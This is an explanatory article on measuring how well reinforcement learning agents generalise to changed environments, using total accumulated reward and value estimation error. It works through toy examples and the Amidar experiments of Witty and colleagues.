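# Evaluating whether a reinforcement learning agent generalises: value estimation error and accumulated reward under environment variation

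## Agents, rewards and changed environments

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions, guided by a numerical reward. A program trained this way can score well in the environment where it learned but fail in one that differs only slightly. Researchers test for this with two measurements. Total accumulated reward (TAR) is the reward the program collects in the changed environment. Value estimation error (VEE) is the gap between the reward it predicts and the reward it then gets.

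### Basic concepts

In a simple example, a simulated cart has to find its way to the loading dock of a warehouse whose floor is a grid of squares. The cart is the *agent*, and everything around it is the *environment*. At each time step the environment is in some *state*, which here covers where the cart and shelves are and whether a worker blocks the aisle. The agent picks an *action*, which here is a move to a neighbouring square. The environment then passes into a new state and returns a *reward*, a single number. In this example, the reward is 10 for reaching the dock and 0 for every other move. One run from start to finish is an *episode*, and the agent's rule for picking actions, which may involve chance, is its *policy*. Often the agent gets only an *observation* of the state, such as a camera image that shows only part of the warehouse.

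The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Most algorithms use a discounted version, which multiplies each reward by a *discount factor* once for every step after the first. With a discount factor of 0.9, a cart that starts three moves from the dock and drives straight there has a discounted return of 0.9 × 0.9 × 10, or 8.1. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that discounting favours quicker routes, since without it a slow route to the goal earns as much as a quick one. Zhao adds that discounting makes training with neural networks more stable, so researchers use it even where the task itself has none. An agent's predictions may therefore be discounted when the reported score is not, and anyone comparing the two has to convert one of them first.

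The *value* of a state is the average discounted return an agent receives from that state onwards under a given policy. If a worker blocks the aisle on half of all runs, ending the episode with no reward, the value of the cart's square drops from 8.1 to 4.05. Value also depends on the policy. The same square has a value of 0 for a cart that drives in circles. A *Q-value* is the average discounted return from taking a given action first and then following the policy. If the aisle is clear and the cart backs away one square before taking its usual route, it arrives on its fifth move, so the Q-value of backing away is 0.9⁴ × 10, about 6.6, compared with 8.1 for moving towards the dock.

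### How agents use predicted values

A deep Q-network (DQN) chooses its actions directly from such numbers. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) at DeepMind trained DQNs on seven Atari video games, and the networks beat a human expert on three of them. The network takes in the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and outputs a predicted Q-value for each action the game allows. The agent takes the action with the highest prediction, except that during training it sometimes moves at random to explore. After each move, the algorithm shifts the prediction for that move slightly towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the highest-rated action in the next state. Because the network itself estimates that value, its errors can compound, and the largest of several noisy predictions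 is likely to be too high. Korkmaz (2024), in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, traces research on this overestimation back to 1993. The predictions are also hard to check against game scores, because Mnih and colleagues turned every positive reward into 1 and every negative one into −1 during training, so their networks learned to predict a discounted tally of scoring events rather than the game score.

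An actor-critic agent has an actor, which holds the policy and gives each action a probability, and a critic, which predicts the value of the state. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), from OpenAI, introduced the version known as PPO. PPO runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps, then compares the outcome of each action with the critic's prediction. If the critic put the cart's square at 6 and the cart went on to a return of 8.1, the action has an *advantage* of 2.1, and the update makes it more probable. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any probability by more than about 20 per cent in one round of updates. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82, while a version with no such restraint averaged −0.39, worse than a random policy.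 The critic is trained to reduce the squared error between its prediction and a target computed from the collected data. This *value loss* differs from VEE because it measures the fit to training targets, which need not equal the true value.

Neither design needs accurate value estimates to act well. A DQN whose predictions are all 5 points too high still ranks the actions correctly and makes the same moves. PPO's critic does not choose actions, so after training, the actor can still act well even if the critic is badly wrong. The reason for measuring both accumulated reward and value estimation error is that an agent can do well on one and badly on the other.

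### Why a held-out test set does not carry over

Overfitting is simple to check for in supervised learning, where a model trains on labelled examples. The researcher sets some examples aside, trains the model on the rest, and measures its error on the ones it has not seen. The model's answer to one example does not affect which example comes next.

An agent's actions influence which states it sees. A cart that always turns left, for example, sees only the left half of the warehouse. Mnih and colleagues describe the same effect in training. If the best-looking action is to move left, samples from the left-hand side dominate the data, and when the preferred action changes, the data changes too. Episodes recorded from someone else are therefore a poor test set, because they may consist largely of states this agent would never reach. The recording also doesn't give the correct values for this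 agent, because a state's value depends on the policy. The only way to learn that value is to start the agent in the state and measure the reward it earns.

For years, researchers tested agents by running new episodes in the same simulated environment where the agents had trained. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) criticises two of the field's standard benchmarks, Atari and the robot simulator MuJoCo, for this. It cites several studies in which policies with good scores did badly after slight changes to the environment, and often failed when the experimenter changed only the random seed that sets up an episode.

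In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011) argued that the field was especially prone to misleadingly high scores, because designers can try out settings on a public simulator without limit until an algorithm excels at that one benchmark. In the extreme case, the designer builds the best policy for Mountain Car, a classic control problem, into the program, which then beats every competitor that actually learns. They called such tailoring environment overfitting, and proposed drawing the test environments at random from a stated distribution.

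They also used such a test to compare three versions of a learning method on randomly altered variants of Mountain Car and two other classic problems, tuning on 25 variants of each and testing on 100 new ones. The version that worked out the range of its sensor readings clearly beat one with fixed, overly wide ranges, and roughly matched one that had the correct ranges from the start. In a single environment, adapting would have brought no advantage, because the designer could have looked up the range.

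Their agents kept learning in each test environment, so the tests evaluated the learning algorithm rather than a finished policy. For a finished policy, they considered overfitting to data "typically not a concern" because new episodes were easy to generate. That judgement now looks less sound, given the failures on new seeds that Kirk and colleagues cite.

### Families of environments

Testing a finished policy on a new environment requires specifying what that environment shares with the old one. The usual tool is the *contextual Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process is a mathematical description of one environment: its states, its actions, its rewards, the probabilities of starting in each state, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, which depend only on the current state and action. The contextual version adds a variable, the *context*, which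 is drawn at the start of an episode and fixed until the end. In the definition that Kirk and colleagues use, the context can affect the starting state, the effects of actions, the rewards and what the agent observes, but not the set of available actions. Each context defines a single environment, such as one particular warehouse, so varying the context gives a family of warehouses. A policy's score on the family is its expected return averaged over contexts. *Before We Adapt* (2026) describes most work on the problem as adopting this framework.

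*Zero-shot* testing means the agent gets no training in the test environments and no data from them beforehand. If its policy has a memory, it may still adjust within an episode, but everything it does during that episode counts towards its score.

Kirk and colleagues sorted 55 benchmark environments by what the context changes. Their state variation category covers both the starting position and the arrangement of objects. The table lists these separately because experiments often change one without the other.

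| What varies | Example in the warehouse | Environments offering it (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Start state | The cart begins in an unfamiliar aisle | 42, counted together with layout |
| Layout | Someone has moved the shelves | 42, counted together with start state |
| Observation | New lighting changes the camera image | 29 |
| Reward | A different dock now pays the 10 points | 20 |
| Dynamics | A wet floor makes the cart slide an extra square | 19 |

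The kinds of variation that are easier to build are more common. Recolouring a scene or rearranging its objects is easier than writing a physics engine with adjustable settings, so evidence about generalisation probably leans towards appearance and layout. Of the 55 environments, 34 vary more than one thing at once, and a drop in score there does not by itself show which change caused it. Only one varies dynamics alone, and none varies reward alone. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) is one study of changed physics, in which the context sets properties such as gravity and friction while the reward function stays fixed.

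If a test changes the reward by moving the rewarded dock, and nothing in the cart's observations indicates the new location, no policy could do well in every context, so failure is weak evidence about generalisation. For this reason, Kirk and colleagues note that the agent often needs some indication of the goal.

Some experimenters alter a game in the middle of play. The altered situation can count as the start state of a new episode, so the context still stays fixed within each episode.

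### Training sets, test sets and the gap between them

Researchers can divide a family of environments into training and test sets, as in supervised learning, with whole environments in place of single examples. Procgen, a suite of arcade games from OpenAI, is the standard case. A random seed generates each level, the agent trains on 200 levels, and the test draws on the full range of seeds. This is *in-distribution* testing, because the training levels are a random sample from that range. Kirk and colleagues would like at least a mild form of it, with a few seeds held back from training, to become standard throughout reinforcement learning.

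*Out-of-distribution* testing draws the test environments from a different distribution than the training environments, as when a robot trains in simulation and then has to work in a real building. Adjustable settings are much better suited to designing such a test than seeds, because nobody can tell from a seed how different one level is from another. Suppose the cart trains in warehouses with 5 to 10 aisles, on floors from dry to damp. A test with 7 aisles and a slightly damp floor is within the training range and requires interpolation, whereas 20 aisles or sheet ice would require extrapolation. If every damp floor in training was in a small warehouse, a large damp warehouse is an intermediate case, because it combines two familiar conditions that the cart has never encountered together.

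The *generalisation gap* is the average return in the training environments minus the average return in the test environments. An agent with a small gap can still perform poorly. Suppose cart A averages 9 in its training warehouses and 6 in new ones, while cart B averages 5 in both. B has no gap, but A performs better in new warehouses. A cart that moves at random would probably have no gap either. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend test performance as the main measure and the gap as a supplement, useful for breaking ties or where a predictable score matters more than a high one.

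The gap also depends on how hard the test environments are. If the new warehouses have longer aisles, every cart will earn a lower discounted return, however well it generalises. To find out how much of a drop comes from the environment, an evaluator can train a second agent, a *benchmark agent*, directly in the changed environment and see what reward is attainable there.

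## The two metrics, defined and worked on a small example

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a game-playing agent with both total accumulated reward (TAR) and value estimation error (VEE). Each is a number for one trained agent in one state. Write r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on for the rewards the agent collects from state s onwards, and γ for the discount factor. Then:

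TAR(s) = the average of r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

v(s) = the average of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

VEE(s) = v̂(s) − v(s)

The averages are over every way the episode could go under the agent's policy. The true value of the state is v(s) and the agent's prediction of it is v̂(s), so a positive VEE means the agent overestimates the value.

Witty and colleagues used two metrics because their definition of generalising well has two parts. The agent's predicted value must be close to the value it actually obtains, and the obtained value must be close to the best attainable. VEE measures the error in the prediction. The best attainable value is usually unknown, so they used TAR to compare agents with each other. If two agents start in the same state, the one that collects more reward has done better, because the best attainable value is the same for both.

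### Four agents and one decision

The simplest case with a choice is a one-step episode. The agent takes either action A, for a reward of 10, or action B, for a reward of 2. With a single reward there is nothing to discount, so TAR equals the true value. Four agents predict different returns for the two actions, and each takes the action with the higher prediction.

| Agent | Prediction for A (true return 10) | Prediction for B (true return 2) | Action taken | TAR | VEE |
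|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | A | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 22 | A | 10 | +20 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | B | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | B | 2 | +10 |

Agent 3 has the same VEE as Agent 1 but earns a fifth as much reward. It predicts its own low reward exactly. It wrongly values A at 1 instead of 10, but because it never takes A, this error doesn't affect its VEE. Agent 2 has the worst VEE of the four but ties for the best TAR, because it overestimates both actions by 20 points and so still ranks them correctly.

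TAR can't separate Agent 3 from Agent 4, but the difference between them matters if anyone relies on their predictions. Suppose an operator takes over whenever the predicted return falls below 5. Agent 3 predicts 2, so the operator takes over. Agent 4 is about to do equally badly, but it predicts 12, so the operator doesn't intervene.

Now suppose both actions give a reward of 0. Every agent then has a TAR of 0, however well it generalises, so only the predictions can distinguish them. An agent that predicts 0 has a VEE of 0, and one that predicts 15 has a VEE of +15. Witty and colleagues give this as an advantage of VEE, because TAR depends on how hard the state is. But a critic that outputs 0 for every state also has a VEE of 0 here, so a VEE near 0 in a state with no available reward is weak evidence of generalisation unless the same agent predicts high values in states where it earns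 high rewards.

Witty and colleagues also trained a benchmark agent in each altered situation. Its score is a lower bound on what is attainable, but a higher score may be possible, since the benchmark agent's training can go badly.

### Averaging over states

An evaluation covers many states, so the evaluator has to decide how to combine the errors. Suppose an agent overestimates the value of one state by 10 and underestimates the value of another by 10. Its average signed error is 0, the same as for an agent with perfect predictions, but its average absolute error is 10 and its average squared error is 100.

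An agent with errors of +20 and 0 also has an average absolute error of 10, but its average squared error is 200, because squaring gives large errors more weight. Its average signed error is +10, the only one of the three figures that shows the direction of the error. Witty and colleagues define VEE as a signed error and allow squared error as an alternative in their definition of generalisation. Reporting both the signed and absolute averages avoids most of the ambiguity.

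The size of an error also has to be judged against the true value. An error of 10 is small if the true value is 2,000 and large if it is 20. In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) divide absolute errors by the average true value for the task, which keeps all results within a task on one scale. Witty and colleagues divide the VEE of each test condition by the TAR of that same condition. If an agent's VEE stays at 5 while its TAR drops from 50 to 10, its normalised error rises from 0.1 to 0.5, so its predictions appear to get worse when only its reward has changed.

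### Measuring the true value

The agent's prediction is easy to read off. For a DQN it is the highest of the predicted Q-values, and for an actor-critic agent such as PPO it is usually the critic's output. The true value takes more work:

1. Set the simulator to the chosen state and record the agent's prediction.
2. Run the agent's policy from there to the end of the episode and compute the discounted return. One such run is a *rollout*.
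3. Repeat from the same state and average the returns.
4. Subtract the average from the prediction.

If neither the environment nor the policy involves chance, one rollout is enough to find the true value. Otherwise, the number of rollouts matters. In the warehouse where a worker sometimes blocks the aisle, the cart's return is either 8.1 or 0, and the true value is 4.05. An agent that predicts exactly 4.05 will appear to be off by 4.05 after one rollout. After 100 rollouts, the average return will typically differ from the prediction by about 0.4.

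With one rollout in each of many such states, this perfect agent's signed errors average out to about 0, while its absolute errors stay at 4.05 however many states the evaluator adds. The evaluator can therefore use a few rollouts in each of many states when averaging signed errors, but needs many rollouts per state when averaging absolute or squared errors.

Two studies measure value estimation error at scale. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) compares a critic's average prediction over 10,000 states with the average discounted return of 1,000 episodes started from states in the *replay buffer*, the store of past experience from which the agent learns. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) ran trained Atari agents and computed a discounted return from every state they passed through. This method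 takes less computation, since one long episode yields thousands of returns, but it covers only states the agent reaches by itself, so testing an altered state requires starting an episode there. Both studies compare averages with averages, so positive and negative errors can cancel.

The rollouts have to follow the policy that the prediction is about. A DQN's prediction assumes that the agent always takes the highest-rated action. Van Hasselt and colleagues scored their agents with 5 per cent of moves chosen at random, to vary the games. That is reasonable for comparing scores, but if random moves reduce reward, returns from such games would make an accurate DQN look too optimistic.

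Some critics predict more than reward. Soft actor-critic, a method common in simulated robotics, gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions varied, and its critic learns to predict reward and bonus together. Subtracting a return computed from reward alone from that prediction would count the bonus as error. *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic* (2024) corrects for this by including an estimate of the bonus in the reference value, and averages each measurement over five starting states.

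### Discounting, cut-offs and clipped rewards

VEE uses discounted rewards and TAR does not, so subtracting TAR from an agent's predicted value gives the wrong error. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 on each of 100 steps, with a discount factor of 0.99. Its TAR is 100, but the value of its starting state is (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99), or about 63. If the agent predicts 63, it is right, but subtracting TAR would show an underestimate of 37. If it predicts 100, subtracting TAR would show no error, although the agent has overestimated the value by about 37.

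Witty and colleagues' formula for value discounts the first reward as well as the later ones, which multiplies every value by an extra factor of γ. When γ is 0.99, this changes each value by only 1 per cent, but a DQN's training target leaves the first reward undiscounted, so the rollout calculation should too.

Rollouts also have to stop at some step T, but a long enough rollout keeps the resulting error in the discounted value small. If no reward exceeds 1, the rewards after step T can add at most γᵀ / (1 − γ). At a discount factor of 0.99, that limit is 37 for a rollout of 100 steps, 0.7 for 500 steps and less than 0.01 for 1,000.

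TAR has no such limit, because a late reward counts as much as an early one. In a game that a good player can keep going indefinitely, TAR depends on how long the evaluator lets the game run. Van Hasselt and colleagues stopped after 5 minutes of play in one test and after 30 minutes in another. In the longer test, the agent took over from a position in a human expert's game, and the 30 minutes included the human's play up to that point. A later starting position therefore left less time to collect reward, which would matter when comparing TAR between starting positions.

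Reward clipping creates another difference between the two metrics. Like Mnih and colleagues, both van Hasselt's and Witty's teams clipped rewards to at most 1 during training. Suppose a coin in a game pays 10 points and a treasure pays 500. An agent that collects ten coins has a clipped total of 10 and a score of 100, while one that collects a single treasure has a clipped total of 1 and a score of 500. VEE must use clipped rewards because the agent learned to predict those. TAR can use either, but the coin collector ranks higher with clipped rewards and the treasure collector ranks higher with unclipped ones.

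### When accurate predictions guarantee good actions

Agent 3 could have a VEE of 0 and still choose poorly because VEE did not include its prediction for A. Accurate predictions for every action in every state do limit how much reward an agent can lose. Singh and Yee proved this in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (1994) by extending a result that Bertsekas published in 1987.

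The optimal Q-value of an action is the return from taking it and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose every Q-value the agent predicts is within d of the optimal one, and the agent always takes the action it rates highest. If the best action in some state is a but the agent takes b, it must have rated b at least as high as a. Its rating of a is at most d too low and its rating of b is at most d too high, so the optimal Q-value of a exceeds that of b by at most 2d.

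That is the cost of one wrong choice followed by perfect play. The agent may choose wrongly again on the next step, and on every step after that, with each loss discounted once more than the one before:

loss ≤ 2d + γ·2d + γ²·2d + … = 2d / (1 − γ)

At a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 200d, which is a weak guarantee. If the reward is at most 1 per step, no state can be worth more than 100, and an error of 0.5 is enough to permit a loss of 100. The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* give a limit for state values of 2γ/(1 − γ) times the error and describe it as probably loose. The four agents show similar looseness in one-step episodes, where the limit is 2d. Agent 4's largest error is 10, which would permit a loss of 20, but it loses 8. Agent 2's largest error is 20, and it loses nothing.

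Unlike this proof, VEE compares the prediction with the reward the agent itself will collect rather than the reward from perfect play, and it covers only the action the agent takes. The first difference does not weaken the bound. If every predicted Q-value is within d of the agent's own true Q-value, the same reasoning shows that no single change of action can gain more than 2d, so the total loss again stays below 2d/(1 − γ).

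Leaving out the other actions removes the guarantee. Agent 3 loses 8 with a VEE of 0. If the reward for A were 1,000 instead of 10, the agent would lose 998, and its VEE would still be 0.

Witty and colleagues' definitions require accurate predictions for every action in states outside an agent's usual path. The VEE they measure uses only one value per state, so it tests less than the definitions require. An evaluator could test every action by forcing each one in turn as the first move, rolling out the policy from there, and comparing the resulting return with the Q-value for that action. This multiplies the number of rollouts by the number of actions, and it works only for agents that predict Q-values, which PPO doesn't. The proof doesn't cover PPO either, because PPO's actor doesn't choose actions by their predicted values.

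Singh and Yee warn that an agent can lose little value and still behave badly. Suppose the warehouse cart starts 50 moves from the dock, with a discount factor of 0.9. Driving straight there is worth 10 × 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.06. A cart that never arrives therefore loses only 0.06 in value, but its TAR is 0 instead of 10.

In practice, nobody can compute d for a video game because the optimal Q-values are unknown, but researchers can calculate them exactly for a small artificial environment. *On the Reduction of Variance and Overestimation of Deep Q-Learning* (2019) uses a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves and a reward of +1 at the goal and −1 elsewhere. Over 50 training runs, DQNs trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, overestimated the optimal values less than a plain DQN did.

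VEE compares an agent's predicted value with the true value of its own policy, not with the optimal value. If the best policy would earn 10 from some square, and an agent predicts 10 but earns 2, its error against the optimum is 0 but its VEE is +8. In a grid this small, an evaluator can also compute the agent's true values without rollouts, by solving a system of linear equations, one for each square.

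### Why Bellman error is a poor substitute

Rollouts are slow, but the training data allows a faster check. The true value of an action equals the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the next state and action. The *Bellman error* is the difference between the two sides of that equation when the agent's predictions replace the true values. Computing it requires only recorded moves, and it is closely related to the value loss that many agents reduce in training. If the Bellman error is 0 for every state and action, every prediction is correct.

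Short of that ideal, the Bellman error is a poor guide to value error, as Fujimoto and colleagues show, partly because errors at successive steps can cancel. The Bellman error equals the value error at the current step minus γ times the expected value error at the next. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent whose predictions are all 1 too high has a Bellman error of 1 − 0.99, or 0.01. If each prediction is instead 1 too high or 1 too low at random, the value errors are the same size, but the average size of the Bellman error is 1, a hundred times as large. Predictions that are all 100 too high also produce a Bellman error of 1. An average Bellman error of 1 can therefore correspond to an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

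This is a problem for tests of generalisation because an agent that uniformly overestimates how rewarding a changed environment is makes errors that cancel in this way.

The data can also be incomplete. Suppose an environment gives no reward in any state, and the data contain only one move, from a first state to a second. Predictions of 99 for the first state and 100 for the second satisfy the equation exactly, because 99 = 0 + 0.99 × 100, but both should be 0. The error in the second prediction can't be detected from the data because they don't include what follows the second state.

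To see whether this happens in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues trained new networks to predict the values of fully trained agents on five simulated robot tasks. One method minimised the Bellman error directly. Another, closer to how a DQN learns, moved each prediction towards a target held fixed for a while. They took the true values from rollouts. The training data came either from the agent itself or from versions of it with increasing random noise in their actions. The table gives their results for the humanoid robot, with the value error as a fraction of the average true value.

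| Method | Source of training data | Bellman error (squared) | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct minimisation | The agent itself | 1.11 | 0.06 |
| Direct minimisation | The noisiest version | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Fixed targets | The agent itself | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Fixed targets | The noisiest version | 483.69 | 0.10 |

With the noisiest data, direct minimisation reached its lowest Bellman error on this robot, but its predictions were off by 63 per cent of the average value. The method with fixed targets had a Bellman error thousands of times larger, yet its predictions were far more accurate. Fujimoto and colleagues found that this method's own training loss was no more closely related to value error than the Bellman error is.

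They did find a strong correlation between the two errors when they compared networks trained by the same method and tested them on the agent's own states. A falling Bellman error during one training run may therefore be a fair sign of progress on familiar states. A changed environment may put the agent in states missing from its training data, where a low training loss is not evidence of a low VEE.

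### Overestimation from taking the maximum

A DQN's prediction errors tend to be positive even before the environment changes. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and the network's prediction for each is equally likely to be 9 or 11. Each prediction is right on average, but the training target uses the higher of the two, which is 11 in three cases out of four, so the state's value in the target averages 10.5 instead of 10.

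Van Hasselt and colleagues calculate that this bias is (m − 1)/(m + 1) for m equally good actions whose errors are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. That gives 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten. They also prove a lower bound that doesn't depend on how the errors arise. If the predictions for m equally good actions average to the true value but are not all correct, the highest exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)), where C is the average squared error. With five actions and C equal to 1, the bound is 0.5. Noise in the environment, too little data and a network that is too simple can all cause this overestimation.

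The bias then spreads backwards, because each inflated prediction enters the target for the state before it. As a rough illustration, if taking the maximum adds 0.1 at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, the inflation e settles where e = 0.99 × (e + 0.1), so e = 9.9, about a hundred times the original bias. In real training the inflation varies between states, and this variation does harm because it can change which action looks best.

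Van Hasselt and colleagues compared DQN's predictions with actual discounted returns on 49 Atari games and found overestimation in all of them. In Pong, the agent overestimated slightly but still played optimally, much like Agent 2. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the predictions grew so large that they had to be plotted on a logarithmic scale, and scores fell when the overestimation began.

Their remedy, Double DQN, uses the current network to choose the next action and an older copy of the network to estimate that action's value. An action that the current network overestimates by chance is then less likely to be given an inflated value. With no other change to the algorithm, the median score over the 49 games rose from 93.5 to 114.7 per cent, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester 100. This is good evidence that the overestimation had been reducing reward. *Deep Double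 Q-learning* (2025) describes the remedy as only partial. The copy is not independent of the current network, and the two are briefly identical each time the algorithm refreshes the copy.

Actor-critic agents can also overestimate values, even without taking an explicit maximum over actions, because the actor learns to prefer actions that the critic rates highly, including those it rates too highly. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* examines this overestimation in simulated robots.

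A positive VEE in a changed environment is therefore weak evidence of poor generalisation on its own, since the agent may have overestimated by just as much before the change. The evaluator also needs to measure VEE in the same way in the unchanged environment and use the difference between the two values to judge generalisation. Witty and colleagues included an unaltered control condition when they tested their agent on the game Amidar.

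## Altering the state of a mastered game (Amidar)

Amidar is an Atari game that resembles Pac-Man. The player moves around a grid of tracks and scores the first time it covers each line segment between junctions. Five enemies move along the same tracks, and the episode ends when the player touches one. The game has no randomness. The player always starts in the same place, and the enemies always follow the same routes.

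Witty and colleagues trained a DQN on Amidar until its reward stopped rising. They then started it on an otherwise unchanged board with one segment already filled in. The agent earned about a tenth of its usual reward, even though the level was, if anything, easier to finish with one fewer segment to cover. Their other experiments test how common such failures are, and whether the agent's predictions fall along with its reward.

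### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

Witty and colleagues sort the states of a game into three sets. *On-policy* states are those the trained agent reaches by following its policy from the usual start. *Off-policy* states are those the agent's policy does not reach from that start but some other policy could. *Unreachable* states are valid states of the game that no policy can reach from the usual start. A state counts as reached only if the probability of reaching it exceeds a small threshold.

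They illustrate this with a small grid in which every move takes the agent one column to the right, either straight ahead or up or down a row. The agent starts at a fixed square, so it can never get to the top left corner, but an agent placed there could still reach the goal. The Amidar board with one segment filled in is similarly unreachable, because the player hasn't covered anything at the start of a normal game.

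Each set has its own definition of good performance. The evaluator picks two small tolerances, δ for prediction errors and β for lost reward.

| Set of states | Name of the ability | What the definition requires |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | Repetition | In every state, the predicted value is within δ of the true value, and the true value is within β of the best attainable |
| Off-policy | Interpolation | The same, for the Q-value of every action in every state |
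| Unreachable | Extrapolation | The same, for the Q-value of every action in every state |

These terms don't depend on the size of the change, so even a board with one extra filled segment requires extrapolation in this sense. The definitions are also stricter than the experiments, because an agent fails a definition if it does badly in a single state, whereas the experiments average over a sample of states.

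Both Amidar and a DQN that always takes its highest-rated action are deterministic, so the on-policy states are the states of a single game. An agent could therefore pass a test of repetition by memorising one sequence of moves. Witty and colleagues point out that much published work tests only repetition.

They also argue that interpolation isn't enough, using the example of an agent that stores a separate number for every state and action in a table. With enough exploration, it could learn the correct values for every reachable state and pass the tests of repetition and interpolation. Most people still wouldn't say that it generalises, because nothing it learns about one state affects its predictions for another. Testing it on unreachable states would reveal this, since training never updates their entries in the table. Unreachable states are also useful to an outside evaluator who has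 the training environment but no record of the training itself, because the agent can't have seen them, whereas it may have come across any off-policy state while exploring.

Witty and colleagues test agents in positions that can never arise in play because they are concerned with agents that people use elsewhere, such as a self-driving car that learned on ordinary roads and later meets fresh paving. These positions don't matter to someone who only wants a high score in Amidar. The researchers advise choosing alterations that match the variation expected in use. They exclude random pixels, which don't correspond to any state of the game, and treat changes to the rules, such as enemies that move differently, as a separate problem called transfer learning.

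### The rebuilt game and its test states

Witty and colleagues wrote a copy of Amidar, called Intervenidar, so that they could control the state of the game. It lets an experimenter choose which of the 88 segments start filled, add new segments, and place the player and enemies anywhere. Enemy positions come from a timetable that mimics the original game. The agent still receives only screen images. These images show the altered game correctly, whereas an adversarial attack alters the image to mislead the network and leaves the game unchanged.

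They made off-policy states in three ways and unreachable states in five.

| Test | How the agent gets into the state | Set |
|---|---|---|
| Human starts | It takes over from a person after 100, 200, and so on up to 900 steps | Off-policy |
| Agent swaps | It takes over from a different trained agent at the same points | Off-policy |
| Random actions | It plays to one of the same points, then makes 10 or 20 random moves | Off-policy |
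| Enemies removed | One to four of the five enemies are missing | Unreachable |
| Enemy shifted | One enemy starts 1 to 20 steps further along its route | Unreachable |
| Segment added | The board has one extra vertical segment | Unreachable |
| Segments filled | One to four segments start filled in | Unreachable |
| Player moved | The player starts on a random free tile, at least one tile clear of any enemy | Unreachable |

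Human starts were already an established test, proposed in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) with positions from a human expert's games. For Amidar, four people played 30 games each, and Witty and colleagues took nine positions from each of 75 games, 675 in all.

For the swaps, they used five of their own DQNs, which differed in network size or training. They expected these agents to play differently but didn't report measuring whether they did. If two agents play alike, one may take over in a state it would have reached anyway, and the swap then tests only whether it can repeat what it already does. A later study of simulated robots used swaps on a larger scale.

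The random moves are a small disturbance. Atari agents usually repeat each action for four frames, a setting that *Rainbow* (2017) lists as standard for DQN and its variants, so 20 actions take about 1.3 seconds at 60 frames a second.

None of the off-policy tests puts the enemies anywhere unusual, because the enemies move on a fixed schedule and are in the same places at step 500 whoever is playing. Human starts and swaps change the player's position and the filled segments, often both at once, so a drop in reward doesn't show which change caused it. The five interventions avoid this problem by changing only one thing each.

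A timetable also makes it easy to intervene incorrectly. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) point out in *Toybox* that an enemy moved by hand will jump to the next position in its table, so the move has no lasting effect. To shift an enemy for a whole game, the experimenter has to change its place in the timetable.

### Lower reward and predictions that were too high

The main agent was a DQN with the best improvements then available. It used the Double DQN training target, a network that estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action, and a replay buffer that samples the most informative experience more often. It trained for about 50 million actions.

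The agent's TAR fell sharply in the altered conditions. Filling segments and moving the player lowered it most. Witty and colleagues found that the agent mostly stood still after these changes, and the episode often ended before it had covered a single segment.

In the unaltered control condition, the agent's value errors were small and roughly symmetric around 0. In every off-policy and unreachable condition, the agent overestimated the value of states. The usual overestimation of DQNs can't explain this result, because it would also have appeared in the control.

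The five interventions also led to shorter episodes than the off-policy tests and a wider gap between predicted and actual value, even though the changes were visually smaller. A person playing normally can change many things at once, but the resulting positions can still occur in the ordinary game.

To see why, Witty and colleagues examined the network's last layer before the output, which turns each image into a list of numbers used to compute the Q-values. They measured how far the lists for the altered boards were from those for boards seen in training. The distances were largest for the two interventions that did the most damage. A board with two extra filled segments looks almost normal to a person, but the network's list for it was far from those for the training boards. Witty and colleagues note that a network could also fail in the opposite way, by treating different states as the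 same.

Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, saw similar failures in Amidar. Their DQN scored significantly worse when they removed a single enemy, and worse still as they removed more. They concluded that it was using the enemies as a "signal" for how to act rather than learning a robust strategy. This is plausible, since enemies that move on a timetable can be used to track time. The study is only partly independent, because its simulator came from Tosch and colleagues, whose team shares members with Witty's.

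Druce and colleagues also built a display that showed viewers the agent's value error and its distance from the training states. In a study with 18 participants, those who had the display rated the system more acceptable (4.02 out of 5, against 2.67), but were only slightly better at predicting how well the agent would play. Druce's version of VEE isn't comparable with Witty's because it adds up the absolute errors over the rest of the episode. The total therefore depends on how long the episode lasts, which favours agents that fail quickly. An agent that is wrong by 20 for 30 steps and then dies gets 600, while one that is wrong by 1 for 1,000 steps gets 1,000.

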